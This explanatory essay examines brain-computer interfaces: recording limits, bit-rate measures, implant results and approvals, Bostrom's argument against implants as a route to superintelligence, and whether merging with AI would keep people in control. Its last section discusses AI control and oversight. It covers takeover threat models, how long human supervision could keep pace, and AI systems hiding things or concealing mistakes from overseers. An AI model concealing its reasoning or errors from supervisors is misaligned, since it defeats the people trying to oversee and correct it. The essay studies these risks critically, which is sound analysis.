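The resolution of ultrasound depends on its wavelength. Sound travels through soft tissue at about 1,540 metres per second, so at 15 million vibrations per second each wave is about a tenth of a millimetre long. A cube of cortex that wide holds a few dozen neurons. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a summary of a meeting of 16 researchers and specialists, gives the same limit and notes that genetic engineering and better image processing may overcome it. Higher frequencies would also show finer detail,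 but the skull absorbs them more strongly. Merge Labs' first device may therefore sit under the skull, on top of the membrane that surrounds the brain, according to Core Memory. It would require surgery but leave the brain tissue untouched.

Biohybrid implants would use living cells to connect the brain to a machine. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which surgeons place neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the cortex, and these neurons then grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would record the added neurons' activity, and light would send signals to them. Two of the patent's twelve inventors, Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, founded a rival company in 2021, Science Corporation, which is developing its own biohybrid device. The cells might form far more connections than a surgeon could make with wires, but nobody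 could choose in advance which neurons they connected to. The patent, which Neuralink received in November 2026, protects the idea but doesn't show that it works in people.

Scalp electrodes, like those in the P300 spellers described earlier, need no surgery, but the skull blurs what they record. Researchers hope that larger AI models will extract more from these recordings. But Ming Dong of Tianjin University told Li (2026), in *Chinese regulators aim to accelerate integration of BCI technology with AI*, that researchers lack enough standardized, high-quality data to train such a model. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also works from outside the head and can locate activity to about a millimetre, but it takes about a second and the person has to lie in a large scanner.

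Doctors can't yet say which implant is safest. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) reviewed penetrating, surface and blood-vessel devices and found that the patient groups were small and sometimes overlapped, and that long-term follow-up was incomplete. Tu counts bleeding, infection and the loss of a function that someone has come to depend on as safety matters, and advises against treating any of these designs as generally safe.

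### Measuring the link in bits

Words per minute and cursor speed are hard to compare, so researchers often convert results into bits. A common formula for a device that offers N equally likely choices and gets a proportion P of them right is

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

where B is the number of bits per selection. The first term is the information in a choice that the device always gets right. The other two are negative and take off the doubt that remains because the device may have picked one of the N − 1 wrong options.

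Take a screen with 32 targets and a device that is right 95 per cent of the time:

log₂ 32 = 5

0.95 × log₂ 0.95 ≈ −0.07

0.05 × log₂(0.05/31) ≈ −0.46

B ≈ 4.47 bits

At two selections per second, the user sends about 8.9 bits per second, compared with 10 if there were no errors. If the device is right only half the time, each selection conveys about 1.5 bits, which is less than half the 5 bits it would convey without errors. If the device is right one time in 32, as it would be by chance, the formula gives zero.

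The formula assumes that every target is equally likely and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong ones. But in ordinary typing, "e" is much more common than "q", and errors tend to fall on neighbouring keys. Tests of cursor control often use a simpler count, which subtracts wrong clicks from right ones. It gives almost the same answer in this example but not always, so two companies' bit rates are comparable only if they used the same test.

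### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Neuralink reports the fastest cursor control. It says that people without paralysis average 8 to 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse, and that several of its participants have reached this range. One, whom the company calls Nick, passed 10 bits per second in his first week. Participants also typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers. These are the company's own figures, selected from its best users, and Tesla Mag gives no error rates for them. They still make it plausible that an implant can match a mouse, which would matter a great deal to paralysed people but offer no gain in speed to people who can already use one.

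The strongest evidence on attempted speech comes from Harrell's implant. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). Over nearly two years, Harrell used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, almost two million words. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that when researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the device got more than 99 per cent of them right from a vocabulary of 125,000.

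The implant performed less well in daily life than in the formal test, with Harrell rating 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct. Because the study had only one participant, it shows that such an implant can stay useful for years, but not how often it would do so in other people.

Measured in bits per second, his speech is no faster than good cursor control. If each word were chosen from 125,000 equally likely options, it would convey about 17 bits, and his average of 56 words per minute would convey about 16 bits per second. But real sentences are far more predictable. A classic estimate for English text is about one bit per letter, which puts his speech at only about 5 bits per second.

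Inner speech, in which a person thinks words without trying to say them, is harder to decode reliably. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people who had severe paralysis. In the best case, their system got 74 per cent of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. To stop the device from picking up words that a user meant to keep private, the researchers had it start decoding only when the participant silently thought the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", as *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes. The method could spare people the tiring effort of attempted speech, but it can't extract an idea that the person has not yet put into words.

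The best recent result for writing signals into the nervous system comes from artificial vision. Science Corporation's PRIMA implant, a wireless chip at the back of the eye, does some of the work of the light-sensitive cells that macular degeneration destroys at the centre of the retina. A camera in a pair of glasses captures the scene, the glasses project it onto the chip in infrared light, and the chip turns the light into electrical stimulation. Holz and colleagues reported a trial of the implant in 38 people in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2025. Of the 32 who completed a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. There were also 26 serious adverse events, in 19 people.

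Users see only in black and white, and the chip has just 378 pixels. This is still a large advance on earlier implants, which produced little more than flashes of light. The chip only stimulates the eye, and the user's visual system does the more difficult task of interpreting the dots.

### Implanted people and approvals

In a Bloomberg explainer of May 2026, Swetlitz, Rai and Tong put the number of people with implants only "in the hundreds". That spring, Precision reported a total of more than 85, Blackrock Neurotech more than 55, Neuralink more than 20 and Synchron 10. These add up to more than 170, well above the hundred or so that Infobae reported in October for clinical trials. Short-term implants probably explain part of the difference, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Precision's grid in March 2025 only for less than 30 days of use in any patient.

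By late November 2026, Neuralink's total had passed 30. Dent (2026) reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the FDA had also allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the larger study the agency requires before permitting sales. Neuralink calls the study, named LINK, the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. Silverman noted in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to test the implant is not approval of it, and that the company had not said how many people would take part or for how long. Neuralink's plan to implant 20,000 people a year by 2031, which Swetlitz and colleagues took from company documents, would require much faster growth.

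China has moved faster on approval. In March 2026, its regulators cleared an invasive BCI for sale and its national health insurance agency gave the device a billing code. Li, writing in the state-run Global Times, called it the world's first such device to reach the market. The claim holds only if one excludes short-term products such as Precision's.

Chinese companies started later and had implanted fewer people than their American rivals. StairMed began China's first clinical trial of an invasive implant in March 2025, about 14 months after Neuralink's first operation, and planned 40 more implants in 2026. Swetlitz and colleagues cautioned that companies have published too little for outsiders to compare how well their systems work.

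### Physical limits on recording

In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013), Adam Marblestone and colleagues asked what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse's brain, millisecond by millisecond. They found that every existing method fell short by orders of magnitude. An electrode can distinguish only a few nearby neurons, light scatters in brain tissue, and magnetic resonance depends on changes in water that are too slow. Hardware inside the brain must also avoid displacing too much tissue or overheating it.

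Fitting a sensor for every neuron into a human brain would leave very little space for each one. The brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres and contains about 86 billion neurons, so each neuron has an average of roughly 14,000 cubic micrometres, or a cube about 24 micrometres wide. (A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre.) If hardware could safely take up 1 per cent of the brain, the share for each neuron would be a cube about 5 micrometres wide, which is narrower than a red blood cell. That cube would have to hold the sensor, its electronics and its part of the wiring.

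Heat is a worse problem, because warming of a degree or two can disturb neurons. If each channel, meaning one electrode with its amplifier and converter, uses 10 microwatts, an implant with 1,024 channels gives off about 10 milliwatts. A million channels would give off 10 watts, half as much as the brain, and 86 billion, one for each neuron, would give off 860 kilowatts. Even if engineers cut the power ten-thousandfold, to a billionth of a watt per channel, recording every neuron would add 86 watts to the brain's own 20.

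The implant must also send its data out. If a chip measures each of 1,024 electrodes 20,000 times a second, at 10 bits per measurement, it produces about 205 million bits per second. Implants can reduce this by sending only the times or counts of spikes, but the processing also uses power. Marblestone and colleagues found that radio links need too much power at high data rates. They thought infrared light or ultrasound might do better, but only if the electronics inside the brain became far more efficient.

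Tissue damage grows with the number of electrodes. Researchers call the ratio of cells damaged to cells recorded the "butcher number". If a device damaged one neuron for every ten it recorded, recording a thousand neurons would damage about a hundred, which is negligible, but recording the whole brain would damage 8.6 billion. The 2023 workshop summary concluded that present ratios are unacceptably high for work on that scale, and favoured light and ultrasound.

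These limits are most serious for recording everything in the brain, which uploading might require. An AI system could do part of someone's thinking by connecting to far fewer neurons, if engineers knew which ones to use.

### What more channels would bring

Neuralink's current implant has 1,024 channels, and its founding team spoke of a million. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰ and a million is close to 2²⁰, the number of channels would have to double about ten times. To reach one channel for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, it would have to double about 26 times:

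log₂(86,000,000,000 / 1,024) ≈ 26.3

Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. This is slower than the familiar pace of computer chips, which is a doubling every two years.

| Target | Doublings needed | At one every seven years | At one every two years |
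|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million channels | About 10 | About 70 years | About 20 years |
| 86 billion channels | About 26 | About 184 years | About 53 years |

Stevenson and Kording counted neurons, mostly in animals, so their trend may not fit human implants, though a crude check suggests that it comes close. Early human trials of the Utah array, the implant now made by Blackrock, used 96 electrodes in about 2004, and Neuralink's first participant received 1,024 in January 2024. The number therefore doubled about every six years. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and a company with enough money could add electrodes faster. Laboratories have used microscopes to follow about a million neurons at once in mice, though only about twice a second and with genetically altered cells. The limits on heat and volume, which none of these rates include, would become more severe with every doubling.

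Channel counts are also a poor measure of how closely a person is connected to a machine. An electrode may pick up several neurons or, like those on Arbaugh's loose threads, none. Placement can matter more than number. Harrell's 256 electrodes support faster communication than Neuralink has reported from 1,024, partly because his are in areas that control speech. Some of the arrays in his implant contributed much more to accuracy than others.

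Extra channels in the same place bring diminishing returns as well. Suppose that n neurons carry the same message, each with random noise of variance σ², and that the noise in any two of them has a correlation of ρ. The noise in their average then has the variance

σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

As n grows, the first part shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same. If ρ is 0.1, averaging 1,024 neurons reduces the variance to about 10.1 per cent of its original value, and averaging a million reduces it only to 10.0 per cent. Real decoders can do better than a plain average, especially when neurons carry different messages. But to gain much from a million electrodes, engineers would have to spread them over brain areas with different functions, which means more surgery and many more decoders to train.

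Most importantly, an interface that only reads brain signals can't put anything into a person's mind. A million electrodes in the motor cortex might give someone excellent control of a cursor, but a far smaller device that could write reliably to memory would come much closer to the life Urban imagined.

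## Whether a direct link would make people think better

Even a device that could write to the brain as easily as read from it might not make its user smarter. The user would still have to make sense of the information it sent, and the brain may already take in far more than it can use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Bostrom's argument

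Chapter 2 of the book compares several routes to superintelligence, including AI, the emulation of human brains, and BCIs. Bostrom thought that BCIs were unlikely to get there. In outline, he reasoned as follows:

1. Putting electrodes in the brain risks infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and cognitive decline, so healthy people would accept the surgery only for a very large benefit.
2. People can already get most of the benefits of a computer through their senses and hands, with much less risk, expense and inconvenience.
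3. The retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to extracting meaning from them.
4. More input would therefore do little to speed up thinking or learning, unless the machinery that interprets it improved as well.
5. That machinery includes almost the whole brain, and an artificial replacement for all of it would amount to a human-level AI.
6. A human-level AI has no need of a skull.
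7. So the BCI route, taken to its limit, turns into the AI route, and the surgery adds nothing.

Premises 1 and 2 concern whether a healthy person should want an implant, and premises 3 to 6 concern whether implants could lead to superintelligence. The latter group might not apply to a device with a smaller aim, such as improving memory somewhat, but the device would still have to be worth the operation.

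Premise 2 has held up well. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a BCI worn on the head and found that users managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with it and 4.8 to 6.4 with the mouse. The best implants do far better but, as described earlier, only match a mouse. Premise 3 is, if anything, too cautious. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and later estimates put its capacity as high as 100 million bits per second, whereas the PRIMA retinal implant has 378 pixels.

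According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom also rejected the idea of downloading knowledge from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, the biomedical engineer Jiang (2026) makes a similar argument about physical skills. A pattern of activity copied from a pianist would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes. Jiang expects that stimulation could speed up practice but doubts that it could replace practice, and leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract concepts into the brain.

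### What implants do to cognition

Bostrom supported premise 1 with a study of people who had received deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. They did worse than other patients on verbal fluency (how many words a person can produce in a short time from a given letter or category), selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory.

Later research confirms that deep brain stimulation can impair thinking, mostly verbal fluency. Combs and colleagues (2015) combined 41 studies with a total of 1,622 patients. They found moderate declines in verbal fluency and small declines in memory, attention and planning after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a common target deep in the brain. Stimulating another target, the globus pallidus, led to fewer declines. The surgery itself seems to be partly responsible. Okun and colleagues (2012) implanted stimulators in 136 patients but left the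 devices off in 35 of those patients for the first three months, and fluency fell in both groups.

These electrodes pass through several centimetres of brain, whereas the arrays in most communication implants go about 1.5 millimetres into the surface. Rubin and colleagues (2023) reviewed the safety of such arrays in 14 people with paralysis who took part in BrainGate, a long-running American trial. Over a combined 12,203 days (about 33 years) of use, they recorded 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. Nobody had an infection inside the skull, and no safety problem forced surgeons to remove a device. These results are reassuring about the worst dangers, but a count of medical events could easily miss a slight loss of fluency.

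A patient may gladly give up a little fluency to stop a tremor, but the same loss would work directly against the purpose of an implant meant to improve thinking.

### Ten bits per second

Premise 4 implies that the brain's ability to use information, rather than the supply of it, limits how fast people think. Zheng and Meister (2024), two Caltech biologists, tried to measure that limit in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second.

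Their simplest example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At about one bit per character, the estimate for English mentioned earlier, this gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The typist's fingers might limit the rate, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information first and act on it later. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. One champion inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 11.8 bits per second. In another contest, a competitor memorized the order of a shuffled deck, about 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds and recalled it after a five-minute wait. He took in about 17.7 bits per second.

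Zheng and Meister collected other estimates from almost a century of research, including these:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | About 5 |
| Tetris, top players | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 |
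| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

The senses collect information far faster than any of these rates. A cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Behaviour uses roughly one in every hundred million of the bits the senses collect.

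The estimate covers only differences that matter to the task. Zheng and Meister define the information rate as

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where A is the range of actions a person might take in the next second and C is the task and everything that has happened so far. H(A) is an observer's uncertainty about the next action. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the full context, such as whether the typist will hold a key down for 91 or 92 milliseconds. Subtracting it removes the noise. Meister told The Transmitter that one way to think of the result is as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

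Zheng and Meister apply this to Musk. They use the term "the Musk illusion" for people's belief that their inner life is much richer than anything they can express. They think people believe this because they could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, and so feel as if they could do them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any number of electrodes, so a telephone would do just as well.

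### What the number leaves out

The number depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives two figures for speech, about 39 bits per second for its sounds and about 13 for its words. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the higher figure still includes much of the redundancy in language. They consider their estimates accurate to within a factor of two, which hardly affects a hundred-million-fold gap.

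Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including these would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

Matt Angle, the head of the implant company Paradromics, accepts a rate of 10 to 50 bits per second but denies that it measures what people care about. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he imagines a carnival game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop if a screen shows a cat and the right hoop if it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could say "left" and have a robot throw the ball, but would miss almost everything that makes the game fun. Angle also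 points out that a decoder may need very detailed recordings to recover a simple decision, much as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a short number plate. He has a commercial interest in high-bandwidth implants, but both points are sound. They justify better devices for people who have lost movement or sight, but give no reason to expect faster thought.

The rate is also a poor measure of how good the thinking is. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 legal moves produces 5 bits in 600 seconds, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A stronger player produces the same number of bits but chooses a better move. This weakens the case for more bandwidth, since an adviser could pass on the best move with 5 bits. The 10-bit estimate makes it unlikely that people would think better by exchanging data faster, but it can't show that they are unable to think better.

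### Whether output is the narrow side

Musk would reply that premise 3 is about getting information into the brain, while the bottleneck is getting it out. People take in information quickly through their eyes but type slowly with their thumbs, so a device that only read the brain could still remove the bottleneck.

There is something to this. In Zheng and Meister's table, people read English about three or four times as fast as they type it. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on how people and AI agents work together, treats the two directions separately and gives the time needed to exchange I bits as

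t = αI/ρ_in + (1 − α)I/ρ_out

where α is the share that flows from the person to the AI agent, ρ_in is how fast the person can express information, and ρ_out is how fast the person can absorb it. Suppose the two exchange 1,000 bits, half in each direction, and the person speaks at 20 bits per second and reads at 40. The exchange takes 25 + 12.5 = 37.5 seconds. If an implant made the person's output instantaneous, it would still take 12.5 seconds, so the exchange would be three times as fast. This is a useful gain, but far from the thousandfold one that talk of a "bandwidth problem" suggests. Any time the person spent thinking would shrink it further.

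A much larger gain would require the brain to produce finished thoughts faster than the body can express them. Advocates can point out that people often know what they mean before they find the words. Jiang agrees that the brain contains far more than a person expresses, and that a good implant could detect some of it, such as a word in preparation or a movement about to start. But a word in preparation may be one of several candidates, and people cancel movements they have begun to prepare. The signal becomes something the person has said only when they select or confirm it. Better prediction can reduce the number of confirmations, as it does when a phone completes a word. Beyond some point, though, a faster decoder would mostly add to the signals waiting for the person's approval.

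Jiang also offers an evolutionary reason to doubt that a much faster stream exists. Mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet their main rhythms have kept similar frequencies. This may be because muscle proteins work at about the same speed in all mammals, so the brain has had to match the body's timing.

This is suggestive at best, though parts of the brain do work faster than the body moves. Lee and Wilson (2002) recorded cells in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, while rats ran along a track. During sleep, the same cells fired again in the same order, about 20 times faster than during the run. But the rats were replaying a route they already knew. No experiment has shown that people form new intentions at close to that speed, and Jiang rightly leaves the size of any hidden stream open.

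### Improving one ability at a time

Premise 5 is the weakest step in Bostrom's argument. It assumes that almost the whole brain limits how well people think, so improving one part would achieve little. If memory or attention were the main constraint, a small device in the right place might help a great deal.

Zheng and Meister's review gives this reply some support. People seem to pursue only one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible lines of play one after another. A shortage of neurons does not seem to be the cause, since a realistic model of a decision-making circuit needs only 2,000 of them, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Zheng and Meister conclude that nobody has convincingly identified the resource that runs out. The bottleneck could therefore be local and repairable, but engineers would first have to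 find it.

The best human evidence comes from research on memory. Hampson and colleagues (2018) studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient saw a picture and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers recorded how cells in one part of the hippocampus, CA3, affected those in the next, CA1, and built a mathematical model of the firing that accompanied successful memories. In later trials, while the patient looked at a new picture, they stimulated CA1 with the pattern the model predicted for a successful memory.

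In the eight patients who received this stimulation, short-term memory improved by 37 per cent compared with their performance without it. A later recognition test showed an improvement of about 35 per cent. These are large effects, but the group was very small. The device helped patients store pictures they had seen in the usual way, and did not supply the content of the memories.

A follow-up by Roeder and colleagues (2024) came closer to writing particular content. For each of 14 patients, the team derived fixed stimulation patterns for categories of pictures, such as animals or buildings. Memory changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, with improvements outnumbering declines by almost two to one. Nearly all the improvement occurred in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. This is encouraging for a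 medical device, but patients with normal memory gained little, which is discouraging for enhancement.

Other methods have given mixed results. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) trained software to recognize when a patient's brain was unlikely to store a word, and stimulated the temporal cortex (on the side of the brain) at those moments. Recall improved by 15 per cent in 25 patients. But when Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region in 49 patients without adapting the pattern to the brain's activity, memory got worse. Timing and pattern evidently matter, so adding current or electrodes would not be enough to improve memory.

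In a study of attention and self-control, Basu and colleagues (2023) found that stimulating deep brain pathways helped epilepsy patients with a task that required them to resist a misleading cue. The effect was larger when the device stimulated only after detecting a lapse. This was again a short experiment in patients, on one task.

Evidence from healthy people comes mainly from devices that need no surgery. In experiments with 150 people aged 65 to 88, Grover and colleagues (2022) applied weak alternating currents through the scalp. Short-term or longer-term memory for word lists improved over four days, depending on the brain area stimulated and the frequency used, and the benefit lasted at least a month. If the result holds up, it will show that memory can improve separately, as the reply to Bostrom requires, but it will also support his premise 2, since the participants improved without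 an implant.

None of these experiments tested whether people reasoned better, and a better memory for pictures is a much narrower gain than higher intelligence. None of them connected the patient to an AI system that contributed ideas.

### Whether an outside module could help sooner

Another reply is that a device can be useful without matching the whole brain. A calculator makes difficult arithmetic easy without improving its user's vision or judgment. A module that handled only calculation, or only the recall of names, could likewise help long before anyone built a complete artificial brain.

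This is correct, so premise 5 fails as an objection to modest enhancement. But the calculator works well on a desk, so an implant is justified only if the module does something for its user that the same program on a phone could not.

One way a direct link might help people think better is by giving them faster access to AI. In the Tetris measurements described earlier, players needed about 200 of the 300 milliseconds to select the button. An implant that removed those 200 milliseconds would save someone who consulted it 1,000 times a day a little over three minutes. The saving might matter more than that, because people could start delegating small steps that are not worth a button press today. Faster access would make almost no difference to a question that takes an AI system an hour to answer.

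An implant could also help without being asked. If it detected that someone was struggling to recall a colleague's name, it could supply the name. A phone can't do this without access to the brain signal. But the device would only need to read the brain, since an earpiece could speak the name. The strongest reason to write to the brain is therefore to convey content that is hard to express in words or pictures, and nobody has shown that a device can do this.

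### A model of interfaces and added brain tissue

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, reaches a conclusion close to Bostrom's by different reasoning. Kitamura asks whether people trying to keep up with AI would do better to add machines to their brains, add brain organoids (small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells), or combine the two.

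The model starts with a natural brain of processing capacity Φ_H. An organoid adds ΔΦ and a machine adds ΔΦ′, and with good enough engineering either addition can grow without limit. Two assumptions distinguish organoids from machines. The first is that larger organoids pose a greater risk to the user's sense of identity, while machines pose none. The second is that any processing that directly determines whether the user's consent is valid must take place in the user's brain.

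The second assumption produces the main result. The brain can exchange information with the machine only as fast as it can process it, so the flow I_flow can't exceed Φ_H. If g is the function that turns brain capacity and information flow into the capacity to give valid consent, then

I_BMI = g(Φ_H, I_flow) ≤ g(Φ_H, Φ_H)

The right-hand side is fixed for any given brain, however powerful the machine becomes. An organoid counts as part of the brain, so adding one raises the limit. Kitamura then assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially, so that it first overtakes the natural brain and later exceeds the most that an interface can offer. After that, only organoids, alone or combined with an interface, can keep up. Kitamura prefers the combination because it needs less added tissue and so poses less risk to identity.

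The paper contains no measurements, and its conclusion that interfaces alone can't raise intelligence beyond a certain level depends almost entirely on the assumption about consent. According to Kitamura, a brain with an interface has no upper limit on its processing capacity. The limit is on the capacity for consent, and it limits intelligence only if people refuse any help they can't fully check. Many people already accept such help. For example, a patient can validly consent to an operation without being able to perform it or follow every step. If consent to a general plan is enough, the limit could be far higher than the brain's own capacity, or might not matter at all.

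The advantage of organoids depends just as much on how Kitamura defines the model's terms. Kitamura counts the new tissue as the user's own brain when judging consent, but also treats it as a threat to the user's identity. If the tissue were not part of the user, its decisions would be no more the user's own than a machine's would be. The model also leaves out the connection between the organoid and the original brain, which could be as much of a bottleneck as the connection to a computer. In the model, machines pose no risk to identity only because Kitamura measures that risk by the size of the organoid.

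Much of the rest of the argument depends on exponential growth, which eventually overtakes any fixed limit. Suppose AI starts level with the natural brain and doubles in ability every year. An interface with a ceiling of twice human capacity would keep up for one year, and one with a ceiling of a thousand times human capacity would keep up for about ten. To keep pace, organoids would also have to double in capacity every year. If capacity grew in proportion to tissue, after ten years the user would need about a thousand brains' worth, weighing well over a tonne. Kitamura acknowledges that the model does not address how quickly each technology could improve.

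## Whether merging would keep people in control of advanced AI

Kitamura models how people could keep pace with AI. Most advocates of merging care about this because they fear that people who fall behind will lose control of AI altogether.

### The argument for merging

In his 2017 essay, Altman argued that two species will come into conflict if both want something that only one can have, in this case dominance. He wanted people and AI to form one team whose members all cared about one another's well-being, so he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes that phrase in order to attack it. Musk's argument for merging, described earlier, is that people communicate too slowly to keep up with fast AI systems.

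In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, considered a future in which benevolent superintelligent machines keep people as something like pets. He objected that people would no longer have meaningful agency over the world. He thought that BCIs might let people take part in each step of an AI system's decisions, which would give them less reason to leave high-level planning to the machine.

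Pugnet's manifesto *Phase Lock* (2026) contrasts two ways of keeping AI on people's side. "Alignment-by-control" constrains an AI system from outside, while "alignment-by-integration" couples it directly to human values and intentions. Pugnet thinks control can work for a few more years but only integration will last. He also thinks people have limited time to settle the terms of integration before AI systems become too powerful to steer.

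Put together, the argument runs:

1. AI systems will become far more capable than people.
2. If they remain separate from people, the two sides will come into conflict and people will lose.
3. People can't prevent this from outside, because they are too slow to follow and direct such systems.
4. A direct link to the brain would make people fast enough.
5. An AI system joined to a person would pursue that person's goals.
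6. People joined to AI systems could hold their own against AI systems with no human part.
7. So merging would keep people in control.

Altman's comparison with species makes conflict look more certain than it is. Rivals fight over dominance only if both seek it, and an AI system won't necessarily seek it just because it is separate and capable. Belonging to one species hasn't kept humans from fighting wars, and people who had merged with AI systems could fight one another too. The outcome depends on what the AI system pursues. If it pursues something harmful, the danger that gives people good reason to fear it also gives them good reason not to connect it to their brains.

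### How long a faster link would help

niplav's objection, mentioned earlier, was that a faster link gives people only a constant advantage, and it is easy to calculate how long that would last. If the amount of supervision that AI systems need doubles every T months, a link that makes people k times as fast at supervising keeps them level for

t = T log₂ k

months. Suppose that T is four months, a round figure for the recent pace of AI progress. A twofold gain would then last four months, and a tenfold gain about 13. The threefold gain calculated earlier, for an implant that made a person's output instantaneous, would last just over six months. Even a thousandfold gain would be gone in 40.

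The devices would also improve, so the advantage might not stay constant. But if people's supervising speed doubled every six years, roughly the rate at which the number of electrodes in human implants has doubled, a tenfold head start would last 14 months instead of 13.

The calculation assumes that the need for supervision grows in step with AI's abilities, but that need might grow more slowly. Checking an answer, such as a finished sudoku, is often much easier than finding it. Other AI systems can do some of the checking, and people can check samples of the work of a system with a good record. The need might also grow faster than AI's abilities if more capable systems took on more dangerous work or became better at hiding mistakes. Some supervision doesn't depend on speed, since reading a plan ten times as fast doesn't help if nobody can understand it.

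An advocate could reply that even a temporary lead would be valuable at the right moment, such as while researchers worked out how to align the first very capable systems. For example, niplav suggests that a person with a BCI might follow an AI system's reasoning as it happened and notice signs that the system was hiding something.

But the devices would have to be ready in time, and *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* warns that the hardware may arrive only after AI reaches human level. Engineers building more powerful AI could also use the devices, and if the devices sped up both their work and safety research equally, safety researchers would gain no lead. niplav allows for one exception, in which a company that cares about alignment gets far ahead in BCIs and supplies them only to organizations that share its aim.

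### The person as a bottleneck

niplav expects the AI system's limits to hold back a merged human-AI pair at first. Once the system surpasses people at most of the work, the person holds the pair back instead, because the system has to wait for the person and translate its ideas into concepts a human can follow.

Computer engineers use a formula for this called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose that a share h of the work must pass through a person who works at a fixed speed, and that AI does the rest s times as fast as a person would. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

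1 / [h + (1 − h)/s]

This factor can't exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. For example, a project might take people 100 hours, including 5 hours of decisions that a person must make. If AI did the other 95 hours of work instantly, the project would still take 5 hours, so AI could make it at most 20 times as fast.

| Speed of AI compared with a person | AI alone | AI, with a person doing 5 per cent of the work | The same, with an implant that doubles the person's speed |
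|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| 100 times | 100 | 16.8 | 29.0 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 19.6 | 38.5 |

The implant raises the limit from 20 to 40, but an AI system without a human part has no such limit. Organizations that compete on speed would therefore have a reason to reduce the person's share of the work. Cutting that share from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the limit to 100, but the person would then contribute only a fifth as much to the decision.

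Even Kurzweil thought in 2001 that connecting brains directly to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of additional decades, according to a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy that a commenter quotes under niplav's essay. The survey also cites Hugo de Garis, who argued that the electronic part of such a hybrid could be so much more powerful that the biological part would hardly matter.

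The bottleneck is a problem for Buterin's hope that people could take part in every step, because a person and an AI working that way would fall far behind AI working alone. If people made only a few large decisions, such as what a project was for, they could type them. A brain link would help most when decisions come often enough for typing to cause delays, but not so often that a person with an implant couldn't keep up. This middle range shrinks as AI gets faster.

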